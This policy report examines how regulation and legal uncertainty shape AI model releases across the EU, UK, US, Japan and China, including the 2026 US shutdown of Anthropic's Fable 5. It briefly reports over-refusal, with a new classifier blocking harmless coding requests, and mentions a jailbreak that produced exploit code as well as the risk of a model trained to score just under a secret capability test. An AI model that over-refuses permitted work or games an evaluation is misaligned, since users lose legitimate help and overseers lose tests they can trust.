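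These sandboxes remove less of a firm's risk than some financial ones do. A developer agrees on a test plan with the national authority and later receives a report it can use as evidence that its system complies. If it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, the authority can't fine it for breaking the Act. This lowers the expected sanction by the amount of the fine, but the developer is still liable for any harm it causes during the test and still risks lawsuits and a damaged reputation.

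Allen doubts that the fintech record justifies sandboxes for AI. She argues that the firms in a sandbox aren't typical, that officials who work closely with them may come to share their interests, and that regulators can't always pass on what they learn. The FCA, for instance, keeps applicants' proposals confidential, while Japan's government publishes test results. Allen also points to a joint scheme that let fintech firms test in several countries at once. It received 38 applications, but only two firms reached live testing. The AI Act also provides for cross-border sandboxes.

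Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* that some legal uncertainty is useful. The AI Act sets broad requirements, and nobody can say in advance exactly which technical tests would satisfy them, so developers have to try out interpretations and discuss them with auditors and officials. National authorities, standards bodies and the EU's AI Office then collect the results, which the European Commission can use to adjust the rules. Fixing every detail now would cut this process short and might lock in bad tests. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues still want legal certainty in the long run.

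The argument is theoretical, but finance gives some idea of when it holds. American crypto firms spent years in legal uncertainty, and much of what regulators learned came from lawsuits and bankruptcies. Australian sandbox firms didn't have to report their results, and ASIC learned little from them. Luup's scooter tests did help change the law, because the company had to collect safety data and officials had to review it. Uncertainty also burdens the first firms most, as Stern found with medical devices, so an authority that wants to learn from them has reason to give them something in return, such as protection from fines.

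## Do AI developers release later where the law is unclear?

American AI companies release most of their models in Europe at the same time as in the United States. They have held some back, mainly because they were unsure how European data protection law applies to AI. These delays had stopped by early 2026. Where other laws were just as unclear, the same companies often released their models anyway.

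The best evidence is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a 2026 report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation. It covers 375 releases of large language models (the technology behind chatbots) by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11% came to the EU later than to the United States, or not at all. For the UK, the figure was 7%.

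Those shares amount to about 41 releases in the EU and 26 in the UK. Their sum nearly matches the 68 delays and non-releases in the dataset, so the dataset almost certainly counts a model twice if a company held it back in both places.

The researchers used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each case. They "tentatively" named regulation as the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases and other factors in nine, including a shortage of computing power, missing language support and products that weren't ready. Three cases were left unexplained. Public sources may overstate the role of regulation, because a company that is lobbying against a law has a reason to blame it for a delay, and few companies like to announce that a product isn't ready.

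Few of the delays kept Europeans from the best model available at the time. GovAI ranked models with an index that combines many capability tests, and the UK never had to wait for the top-ranked model. The EU waited once, in 2024, when the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus arrived 71 days late. European developers could still build on the model through its API from the first day.

Meta held back the most, about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK. One reason may be that Meta let anyone download its Llama models. A company can switch off a chatbot in one country, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. In the launch calculation described earlier, this makes L, the loss from a ban, much larger. Meta left out Europe when it released Llama 4 in April 2025, according to TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*.

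Delays became rarer over time, and GovAI found none in the first five months of 2026 among models released to the public. European regulators had by then explained more of the law, but the companies had also hired more compliance staff and had more to gain from selling everywhere, so clearer law may not deserve all the credit. (American export controls, which forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, may now be the bigger obstacle for Europeans.)

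### Meta's two pauses

The EU and the UK provide a rare test of the effects of unclear rules because they have nearly the same data protection law. The UK kept the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) when it left the bloc. The GDPR requires a company to have a legal ground for using personal data, such as consent or "legitimate interests", which lets a company proceed without consent unless people's rights outweigh its reasons. When chatbots arrived, no court or regulator had settled whether a company could rely on legitimate interests to train a commercial AI model.

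In May 2024 Meta began telling its European users that it would train AI on their public posts from 26 June, relying on "legitimate interests" as its legal basis. Users could object, but only by filling in a form. The Austrian privacy group noyb complained to authorities in 11 countries. On 14 June Meta paused the plan at the request of the Irish Data Protection Commission, its lead regulator in the EU, and the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO).

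| | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| **Meta pauses training** | 14 June 2024 | 14 June 2024 |
| **Authorities respond** | ICO raises no objection, September 2024 | Joint opinion of national regulators, December 2024; Irish regulator raises no objection, May 2025 |
| **Meta says it will go ahead** | 13 September 2024 | 14 April 2025 |
| **Time from pause to go-ahead** | 3 months | 10 months, plus 6 weeks before training began on 27 May |

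Neither authority formally approved the training. The ICO said that it hadn't, and that Meta remained responsible for complying. The ICO's lack of objection was still enough for Meta to go ahead.

The EU took longer partly because more authorities were involved. The Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national regulators sit, for a common view. The board said that a developer may rely on legitimate interests if it has a genuine interest, needs the personal data to pursue it, and doesn't override people's rights. The board didn't apply this test to Meta. A German consumer organisation then asked a court in Cologne to block Meta's training, and the court refused on 23 May 2025, four days before the training started.

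Meta also released its chatbot in the US first, then in the UK in October 2024 and the EU in March 2025, 18 months after the American launch. In July 2024, Meta announced that it would withhold its next models that handled images as well as text from the EU, blaming the "unpredictable" regulatory environment. It still planned to release them in the UK, where data protection law was almost identical to the EU's.

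The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ambiguity, because EU and UK authorities also enforced the law differently. Maximum fines are similar, at 4% of worldwide turnover, but in May 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States. The ICO's best-known fine against Meta was £500,000, in 2018, under an older law. A company facing the same legal doubt in both places could therefore expect a larger penalty in the EU. GovAI attributes the gap between the EU and the UK to both the EU's more aggressive enforcement and its slower clarification of the law, and the release dates alone can't show how much each contributed.

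European authorities can act quickly, as Italy's data protection authority did in spring 2023 when it restricted ChatGPT over possible breaches of the GDPR. OpenAI blocked Italian users for about four weeks. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) explains that the order covered the service in Italy, although part of the concern was how OpenAI had trained the model. For a company of OpenAI's size, the order mattered more than the later €15 million fine, which an Italian court overturned in 2026.

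In November 2025 the European Commission proposed settling the question by writing into the GDPR that legitimate interests can cover AI development. According to Markeviciute's *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, the European Parliament was still considering the proposal in summer 2026. By then Meta had been training on European posts for a year.

### Were the delayed products lawful?

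Counting delays implies that every late release is a loss, which consumer groups dispute. TechRepublic reports that noyb and BEUC, the European consumer organisation, replied that developers must make products that protect customers' safety and privacy. On this view, a model that arrives late because it broke the law wasn't ready for the market, so its delay isn't a loss.

The two best-documented cases partly support the consumer groups. Before OpenAI returned to Italy in April 2023, it published more about how it used personal data, let Europeans object to that use, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. Meta gave users clearer notices and a simpler objection form. The authorities got changes that people outside the United States could use, but they let both products go ahead without requiring consent, which was noyb's main demand of Meta. The changes look like a few weeks' work,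 which suggests that most of Meta's ten months went on deciding what the law meant.

Some companies may also use delay as a bargaining tool. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) noted that Meta cited the GDPR for its delay, OpenAI the EU's AI Act, and Apple the Digital Markets Act, which makes the largest platforms open up to competitors. In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back its AI features for iPhones in the EU because of the Digital Markets Act. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, called this an open declaration that Apple knew it was disabling competition. Apple released the features in the EU in spring 2025, about five months after their US release.

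Fortune (2025) published a commentary that blamed EU and British regulation for the absence of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, which had launched elsewhere the previous month. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes the UK's approach to AI as less cautious than the EU's. The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act, so the Act can't explain why Sora was late in both places. Data protection law could explain it, since videos often show identifiable people. GovAI also found that images, audio and live video faced greater barriers than text.

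To learn how much the delays helped, researchers would have to compare the American and European versions of each product and check which safeguards developers added while Europeans waited. GovAI's study covers release dates and the reasons for delays, but it doesn't include this analysis.

### American copyright: doubt without delay

Unclear law alone does not make developers wait, since they released generative AI models in the United States before courts had settled how copyright applied to them. American copyright law allows "fair use" of protected works, but until 2025 no court had decided whether copying millions of books and articles to train a generative AI model counted. Authors, artists and newspapers sued nearly every large developer from 2023 onwards. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that someone wilfully infringes, so the total could have been enormous.

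None of the developers stopped releasing models to wait for the law to become clear. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled that September for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. Three days before the settlement became public, the company had announced a funding round that valued it at $183 billion, so launching early and paying later was the better choice for Anthropic.

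American copyright owners usually need years to win money in court, and judges rarely take a popular product off the market while a case is pending. A European data protection authority can order a company to stop processing data within days. Developers seem to respond more to the threat of a quick order to stop. The value that goes to rivals if a firm waits (m in the launch calculation) was also very high in the United States, because each developer knew that its competitors had trained on similar material and weren't going to pause.

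### The AI Act's changing dates

Companies' complaints mention the AI Act more often than any other law, but GovAI found no strong evidence that it had delayed any model. Figueiredo (2026), in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, reports that the researchers warned this could change with enforcement. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, so the dataset covers only ten months in which they applied, all before enforcement began.

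According to *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026), developers of these models have to write technical documentation, explain the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models have extra duties. Other parts of the Act cover particular uses of AI, and the EU postponed some of those parts in July 2026. The dates below come mostly from the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

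| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| **2 February 2025** | Bans on certain practices, such as social scoring |
| **2 August 2025** | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| **2 August 2026** | Commission can enforce those duties; chatbots must make clear that they are AI |
| **2 December 2026** | Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent or child sexual abuse material; older systems must mark the content they generate |
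| **2 August 2027** | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| **2 December 2027** | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring (originally 2 August 2026) |
| **2 August 2028** | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products such as lifts (originally 2 August 2027) |

In the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lawmakers explained that they postponed the high-risk rules because the technical standards that tell firms how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. Without the delay, firms would have had to make their systems accurate and robust, for example, before anyone had published an agreed way to test for those qualities.

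The amendments made it clearer when the high-risk rules will start. The Commission had proposed to link their start to the readiness of the standards, so firms wouldn't have known the date until officials announced it. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). In its press release *Artificial Intelligence*, the Council of the EU promises "greater legal certainty" as a result.

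Firms got that certainty only after eight months of doubt. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, and the final law appeared on 24 July 2026, nine days before the original deadline. Until politicians agreed on the delay in May, firms had to either prepare for a deadline that might move or assume that it would. Those that assumed a delay were right, and they may well count on another in 2027.

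Firms still don't know exactly what many of the high-risk rules require. The Commission has until August 2027 to explain how the rules fit with existing product law, only four months before the first of them apply. The amendments do clarify some of the substance. For example, AI counts as a "safety component" of a product, which can make it high-risk, if it is meant to prevent danger or if its failure would cause danger. Assisting users or improving performance isn't enough on its own to make a feature a safety component.

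### Releasing first and complying in part

Developers of general-purpose models also released them before the rules were clear. The code of practice explaining how to meet their duties under the EU AI Act appeared on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before those duties began. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. Meta refused, saying it created legal uncertainties and went beyond the Act.

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the duties took effect, and Google followed with Gemini 3 in November. Both were available in the EU. Open Future, a European group that campaigns for openness, points out in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that neither company had published a meaningful summary of the training data, only a very brief description much like those for earlier models. When enforcement began a year after the duties took effect, the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin had assessed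 39 summaries and counted 20 still missing, according to its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. The lab also found that many of the published summaries were vague about which models they covered.

The compliance model predicts this when the expected sanction is low. For the first year, the European Commission couldn't fine anyone under these rules. Since August 2026 it can demand documents, test models, order changes, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also have a model withdrawn from the market. But the Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as its first choice, and says it will use its new powers if talks aren't enough.

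The EU's AI Office may also have too few people to do much more. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A developer that expects the office to talk to it before fining it has little reason to hold back a model in Europe over a missing summary.

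### What firms say in surveys

The law looks like a larger obstacle in surveys than in release dates. The App Association (ACT), a trade group, found that nearly 60% of European technology firms reported delays, against 44% of American ones. The group lobbies for small software firms, but Bloomberg reported in 2022 that more than half its money came from Apple, which is fighting several EU rules. Even if the survey's figures are accurate, they suggest that most of the problem isn't specific to Europe, because nearly half of the American firms also reported delays, and the United States has no general AI law.

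Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, surveyed 604 companies with at least 20 employees in 2025. About 53% cited legal obstacles and uncertainty as a barrier to using AI, and the same share cited a lack of technical knowledge. The share of companies using AI still rose from 20% to 36% in a year. Bitkom lobbies for lighter rules, but it had little reason to exaggerate this growth.

Neither survey asked firms to show what they had postponed. Time spent on compliance is a more concrete measure. *From Obligation to Specification* (2026) reports a small survey in which 47% of respondents spent less than ten hours a month on rules such as the AI Act and the GDPR, although they expected to spend much more once the Act applied in full. This suggests that firms are postponing compliance, but not necessarily their use of AI.

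*To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) compares what the public hears about abandoned AI projects with what the people who built them report. In a public database of AI incidents, the study found 91 abandoned systems. Legal concerns played a part in about 40% of these cases, and ethical concerns in nearly 90%. The study also asked practitioners about projects that their organisations had dropped or, in the practitioner's view, should have dropped. Legal concerns came up in one of these 17 projects, while technical and data problems came up in 14.

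The database mostly records systems that caused a scandal after launch, so it is bound to contain many legal disputes. The survey had only 28 usable responses, from volunteers who may not be typical. But it covers projects that companies abandoned without publicity, where a chilling effect should show up, and most of those failed for reasons unrelated to the law.

### Japan: permissive law and slow adoption

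If legal doubt were the main obstacle for firms, AI should have spread fastest where the law is permissive and clear. Japan has one of the most permissive copyright laws for AI. Since January 2019, Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act has let anyone copy protected works for data analysis, including commercial AI training, as long as the purpose isn't to enjoy the works and the copying doesn't unreasonably harm the copyright owners. In March 2024, Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs published its interpretation of those limits.

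Japan's AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, is equally mild. It makes the government responsible for a national AI plan and asks companies to cooperate. Officials can investigate harmful uses and advise the companies involved, but the Act contains no fines and requires no approval before release.

Japanese firms still adopted generative AI more slowly than firms in stricter countries. The 2025 white paper on information and communications from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications compared four countries using online surveys.

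| | Firms that have decided to use generative AI | Individuals who have used it |
|---|---|---|
| **Japan** | 49.7% | 26.7% |
| **Germany** | 76.4% | 59.2% |
| **United States** | 84.8% | 68.8% |
| **China** | 92.8% | 81.2% |

Germany is subject to the GDPR and the AI Act, and Bitkom's members are worried, yet German firms were well ahead of Japanese firms in the ministry's survey. The exact figures may be unreliable because online panels overrepresent people who are comfortable with technology, particularly in China. Bitkom's figure for German firms was less than half as high, partly because it asked a different question about all kinds of AI. But the ministry asked the same questions in every country, and Japan came last by a wide margin.

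Japanese firms worried most often about not knowing how to use generative AI effectively, then about leaking confidential information. Individuals who didn't use it commonly said they had no need for it or didn't know how. Clear legal permission doesn't by itself give a firm a reason to use the product.

AI developers seem to like Japan's permissive rules. OpenAI opened its first Asian office in Tokyo in April 2024. Google brought AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of its search results, to Japan and the UK in August 2024, three months after the American launch, but did not bring them to any EU country until March 2025. So permissive law may well bring foreign AI products to a country sooner, even if local firms are slow to take them up.

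### China's registration system

China is the clearest case of a government requiring approval before a chatbot can launch. Under its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023, a company that offers the public a service able to influence opinion must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Although this is formally only a filing, officials test the model and must accept the filing before the company can open the service to the public.

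The test is fairly concrete. A technical standard from February 2024 calls for companies to prepare at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from subverting state power to discrimination and copyright infringement. At least 90% of a sample of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of at least 500 questions that it should not answer. To prevent companies from passing by blocking everything, the standard also limits refusals to 5% of a set of harmless questions.

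The first companies to present chatbots waited longest to release them to the public. Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023, before the rules were written, and offered it only to invited users. It opened the service to everyone on 31 August, about two weeks after the Measures took effect, and several competitors launched the same day. No company could win customers by releasing first, so waiting put each one at less of a disadvantage than it would have in the United States.

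Registrations then grew quickly. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had accepted 117 services by the end of March 2024, 302 by the end of that year and 748 by the end of 2025. Local offices had also registered 435 applications under a lighter procedure for products built on models that had already passed. These counts include many minor products, and the regulator doesn't publish refusals or waiting times, so they can't show how many services the system kept out.

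The Measures don't apply to companies that develop models without offering them to the Chinese public, which exempts research and most internal business use. Some foreign companies have released late in China or not at all. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their chatbots in mainland China. Apple launched its AI features in the United States in October 2024, but it needed a Chinese partner's registered model to offer them in China, where they were still unavailable more than a year later. Like Tesla with its driving software, Apple waited while Chinese competitors sold similar products under the same rules.

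## What happens when approval is required in practice but not in law?

China requires developers to register a chatbot before the public can use it. No American law does, but in the summer of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each withheld a new model from the general public until the US government agreed to its release. This is informal licensing, in which firms wait for government approval that no law requires. It took shape in about five weeks, and its rules are still secret.

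### A voluntary review, then a shutdown

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an unusual ability to find and exploit software flaws. The White House began developing a way to test such models before release, but officials argued for weeks about how strict it should be, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

President Trump signed the result, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects government networks, decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their hacking ability. Developers can then give the government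 access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", whom officials help to choose. The order states that it authorises no mandatory licensing or preclearance.

The public could wait longer than 30 days, because the trusted partners get the model first. The law firm Skadden advised developers in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the government's 30-day period.

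Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June, before the framework existed. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners that defend computer systems. American and British government testers had helped probe Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an order to cut off access to both models for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. American export law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, so an export rule can apply to a service in California. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time and reportedly had as little as ninety minutes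 to comply, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. When Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the exploit. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter.

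An unnamed White House official gave Politico a different account, calling the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". The government has not published its evidence, and Anthropic had an interest in reassuring its hundreds of millions of customers, so outsiders can't tell whether the order was justified.

### How both companies got their models to the public

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it blocks more than 99% of attempts to use the technique that Amazon reported, but it also stops more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic regarded the blocked behavior as routine defensive work, so by its own account it was overcomplying.

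Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had also agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, and that only approved American organisations could use Mythos 5. Anthropic promised officials early access to powerful new models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for government research. A licensing authority might impose similar conditions, but Anthropic negotiated these in private, and other developers can't tell whether they would face the same ones.

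On 24 June, when OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6, its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. Two White House offices asked OpenAI to release it first to a small group of approved partners. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

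OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 but began with a limited preview on 26 June. The government approved access for about 20 partners, customer by customer, The Next Web (2026) reports. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that OpenAI could go ahead with the launch, and the model reached the public two days later. In an interview covered by Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026), Altman said OpenAI had made many changes during the talks.

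The White House denied approving anything. "No such permission is required or granted," an official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), adding that companies alone decide when to release their models. That accurately describes the executive order, but OpenAI said it had limited the release at the government's request and described the preview as its best route to a wider release.

### The framework that nobody has published

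In late July it was still unclear how the White House review would work, which models it would cover and whether companies could really refuse (Hess, 2026, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*). The White House then met its 1 August deadline but wouldn't disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

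The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House still declined to hand over key documents in early November.

On 29 September Trump signed a separate, voluntary accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised strong internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text suggests that Congress might later turn the promises into law. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers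 reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as self-regulation. Because the promises concern how a company checks itself, they don't clarify whether a developer needs the government's approval to release a model.

### Why secret criteria make firms ask first

Under an ordinary licensing law, a firm can read the criteria, prepare its evidence and challenge a refusal. American AI developers have much less guidance. The NSA's test is classified, so a developer has to ask whether its model is covered. No published rule sets out what would make officials restrict a model that is already on sale. In June the Commerce Department shut down a flagship product within hours, over a finding that the developer considered minor. A developer can lower the risk of a similar shutdown by showing officials its next model early and waiting until they stop objecting.

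The June order took effect at once, so Anthropic couldn't keep selling while a court considered the matter. A quick legal victory was also unlikely, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export decisions from the law ordinarily used to challenge federal agencies.

Waiting can be the better choice even if a shutdown is fairly unlikely. OpenAI asked first and lost 13 days of general release, while Anthropic launched on its own schedule and lost 19 days to a shutdown. If only lost days mattered, asking first would be better when the chance of a similar shutdown exceeded 13/19, or about 68%. But a day of shutdown probably does more harm than a day of delay, because it breaks products that customers have already built on the model. If it did three times as much harm (an invented figure), asking first would be better at any chance above about 23%.

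Developers cannot calculate that chance, because they have one case to learn from and no criteria. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) called the result a "shadow AI policy", in which officials shape the industry case by case without spelling out the rules.

### What changed, and what the public can't see

The government was already testing AI models before June, but that month the tests began to affect when a company could release its product. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, already had agreements to receive major models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. Anthropic puts this cooperation at nearly two years.

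| | Who limited access | Delay or interruption |
|---|---|---|
| **Fable 5 at launch, 9 June** | Nobody | None |
| **Mythos 5 at launch, 9 June** | Anthropic, which offered it only to selected partners | No general release |
| **Fable 5 after 12 June** | Commerce Department | 19 days |
| **Mythos 5 after 12 June** | Commerce Department | At least 14 days for the first approved US organisations, longer for others |
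| **GPT-5.6, 26 June** | OpenAI, at the White House's request | 13 days |

These periods are short compared with Meta's ten-month wait in the EU, but they affected the companies' best models and also kept Americans from using them. Anthropic chose to restrict Mythos 5 before any official ordered it to, so not every limit on access in 2026 came from the government.

Public sources document what happened to two companies over about a month. They don't show whether Google, Meta or xAI changed their plans, or how many later releases went through the framework. If a company weakened or dropped an unannounced model because officials objected, the public would probably not find out. Altman's "many changes" could have made GPT-5.6 safer or merely more restrictive, and outsiders can't compare the two versions.

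Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, writes in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that in October it was also still unclear which models the framework covered, who had a copy and whether it barred companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The question of sharing matters for safety as well as diplomacy, because Britain's AI Security Institute was one of the bodies that tested Fable's safeguards before its launch.

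### The security case and its critics

The argument for early access is that some models could help attackers as soon as they are released, and the government can't undo an attack by recalling the model. Officials who see a model first can warn the operators of power grids and banks, and trusted partners can fix their systems before criminals get the same tool. The Congressional Research Service compares such models to lasers and sensors, which have civilian and military uses and which governments already control. A source told Axios that officials stepped in over GPT-5.6 because it had "Mythos-like" capability, not because they had become stricter in general. Anthropic rates Mythos 5 above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws, which supports the officials' concern.

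Early access also has drawbacks. The Congressional Research Service points out that a government store of sensitive model details would attract attackers, and that a voluntary scheme fails if an important developer stays out.

In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner objects that the president now controls model releases without authority from Congress. He accepts that the government may need to act against a dangerous model, and that the June order may have been legitimate. But he imagines officials giving one political party early access to a powerful model, or blocking one company's release while approving a release by a rival in which the president's family has invested. He offers no evidence that either has happened. He argues that outsiders could not tell if it had, and that the administration has a record of punishing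 its critics. Conner wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, subject to public disclosure and court review.

The Atlantic Council proposes more detailed limits. Officials would publish the criteria for restricting a model, make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm, and send that finding to Congress within 48 hours. An emergency order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. The expiry date would not have helped Anthropic, because the Commerce Department lifted its order after 18 days. Published criteria might have helped, since Anthropic could have checked the Amazon finding against them. The NSA has a reason for some secrecy, because a developer that knew the exact test could train a model to score just below the threshold. The Atlantic Council accepts that some technical details should stay classified.

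Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's White House in 2025, expects the courts to settle the June disputes. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, he suggests that the language in a large language model should count for quite a bit in a legal challenge, which points to the constitutional protection of speech. He would rather regulate the companies that build frontier models than the models themselves. Companies would then have to run themselves responsibly but wouldn't need approval for each release.

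The companies have asked for clearer rules. On the day of the shutdown, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". By the end of June it wanted strong regulation that applied equally to all frontier developers. Altman told employees that the limited rollout was "not our preferred long term model", and OpenAI asked for a "repeatable process", which falls short of a statute. These requests fit the evidence that firms will accept a worse rule if it is clearer. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to want its competitors under the same rules.

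Licensing can protect established companies from newcomers, and informal licensing may protect them more because personal contact replaces written criteria. OpenAI could afford to keep experts in Washington, and Anthropic could offer the government computing power. A start-up with a powerful new model might not know whom to call. However, the threshold should exempt most small developers, and the only companies known to have suffered so far are two of the largest.

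### A change of culture, or fear of one threat?

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June without waiting for the framework. Seventeen days later, OpenAI gave up an open launch because officials asked it to. The government's conduct had changed between the two launches. The country's legal culture can't have changed that quickly, and both companies are based in the same city and work under the same statutes.

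The companies' attitudes seem to have changed much less than their behavior. OpenAI said that government control over access shouldn't become the "long-term default", and Altman announced the limited preview as bad news. Someone who saw only the release dates might conclude that American developers had become as cautious as Japanese firms are reputed to be.

Even a single company can respond differently to different officials. In March the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation it usually reserves for foreign adversaries, and the dispute went to court. In June Anthropic complied with a Commerce Department order within hours and negotiated. The most likely reason for the difference is that the June order cut off all customers from Anthropic's best models at once, while the Pentagon's label mainly threatened its government business.

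Conner reads OpenAI's behavior as a response to an implicit threat, since the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic. If he is right, the summer of 2026 shows that one credible threat can make firms wait, but not that they will keep asking permission. A new administration or a court ruling could lead them to stop.

The timing supports him only in part. A source told Axios that OpenAI had started working with the government on GPT-5.6 before Anthropic withdrew its models. OpenAI may therefore have agreed with officials about the danger, or wanted good relations with a government that is also a customer. But cooperating on testing is different from delaying a launch, and OpenAI had still been planning an open launch.

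A court ruling that export controls can't be applied to a commercial chatbot would help distinguish between these explanations. If developers then went back to launching as soon as they were ready, fear of another shutdown would probably have been the main reason they had waited. If they kept waiting, they would need another reason, such as government contracts or a shared view of the risks.

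## Do firms that need permission invest more in safety?

Firms that need permission test more before launch, because they can't sell without testing. That doesn't always make their products safer. When the United States stopped reviewing some simple medical devices before sale, reports of serious injuries fell, probably because the makers became easier to sue. For newer, more complicated devices such as heart stents, compulsory trials were worth their cost. Nobody has done a comparable study of AI. The AI developers with the best safety grades are American companies that don't legally need approval, but we can't tell from the grades whether that is why they score well.

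### Testing beforehand or paying afterwards

Under prior approval, the authority decides what evidence a firm must produce before it can earn anything. Under liability, the firm chooses its own precautions, which can be an advantage because a firm usually knows its product better than officials do.

Liability gives a firm too little reason to invest in safety when the firm can't pay for the harm it might cause. Suppose a defect would do $100 million of harm, and a $2 million design change would cut the chance of that harm from 5% to 2% (all figures are invented). A large company would save $3 million in expected damages, so it would make the change. A start-up with $20 million can't lose more than that, so it would save only $600,000 and leave the design alone. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof. If the law required the start-up to buy $100 million of insurance, the change would cut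 its premium by about $3 million, giving it the same reason to act as the large company.

Lawsuits also do less to deter firms when harm takes years to appear or victims can't prove who caused it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether AI developers or the customers that buy their systems should be liable for harm. Some firms neglect precautions even though they could be sued, as Uber did in Arizona.

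Approval fails when firms aim only to pass the test. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and controlled pollution properly only during the test. China limits how often a chatbot can refuse to answer in its approval test, which is meant to prevent a similar trick. Even an honest firm may do no more than the authority requires, and the authority can only require tests for dangers it has thought of.

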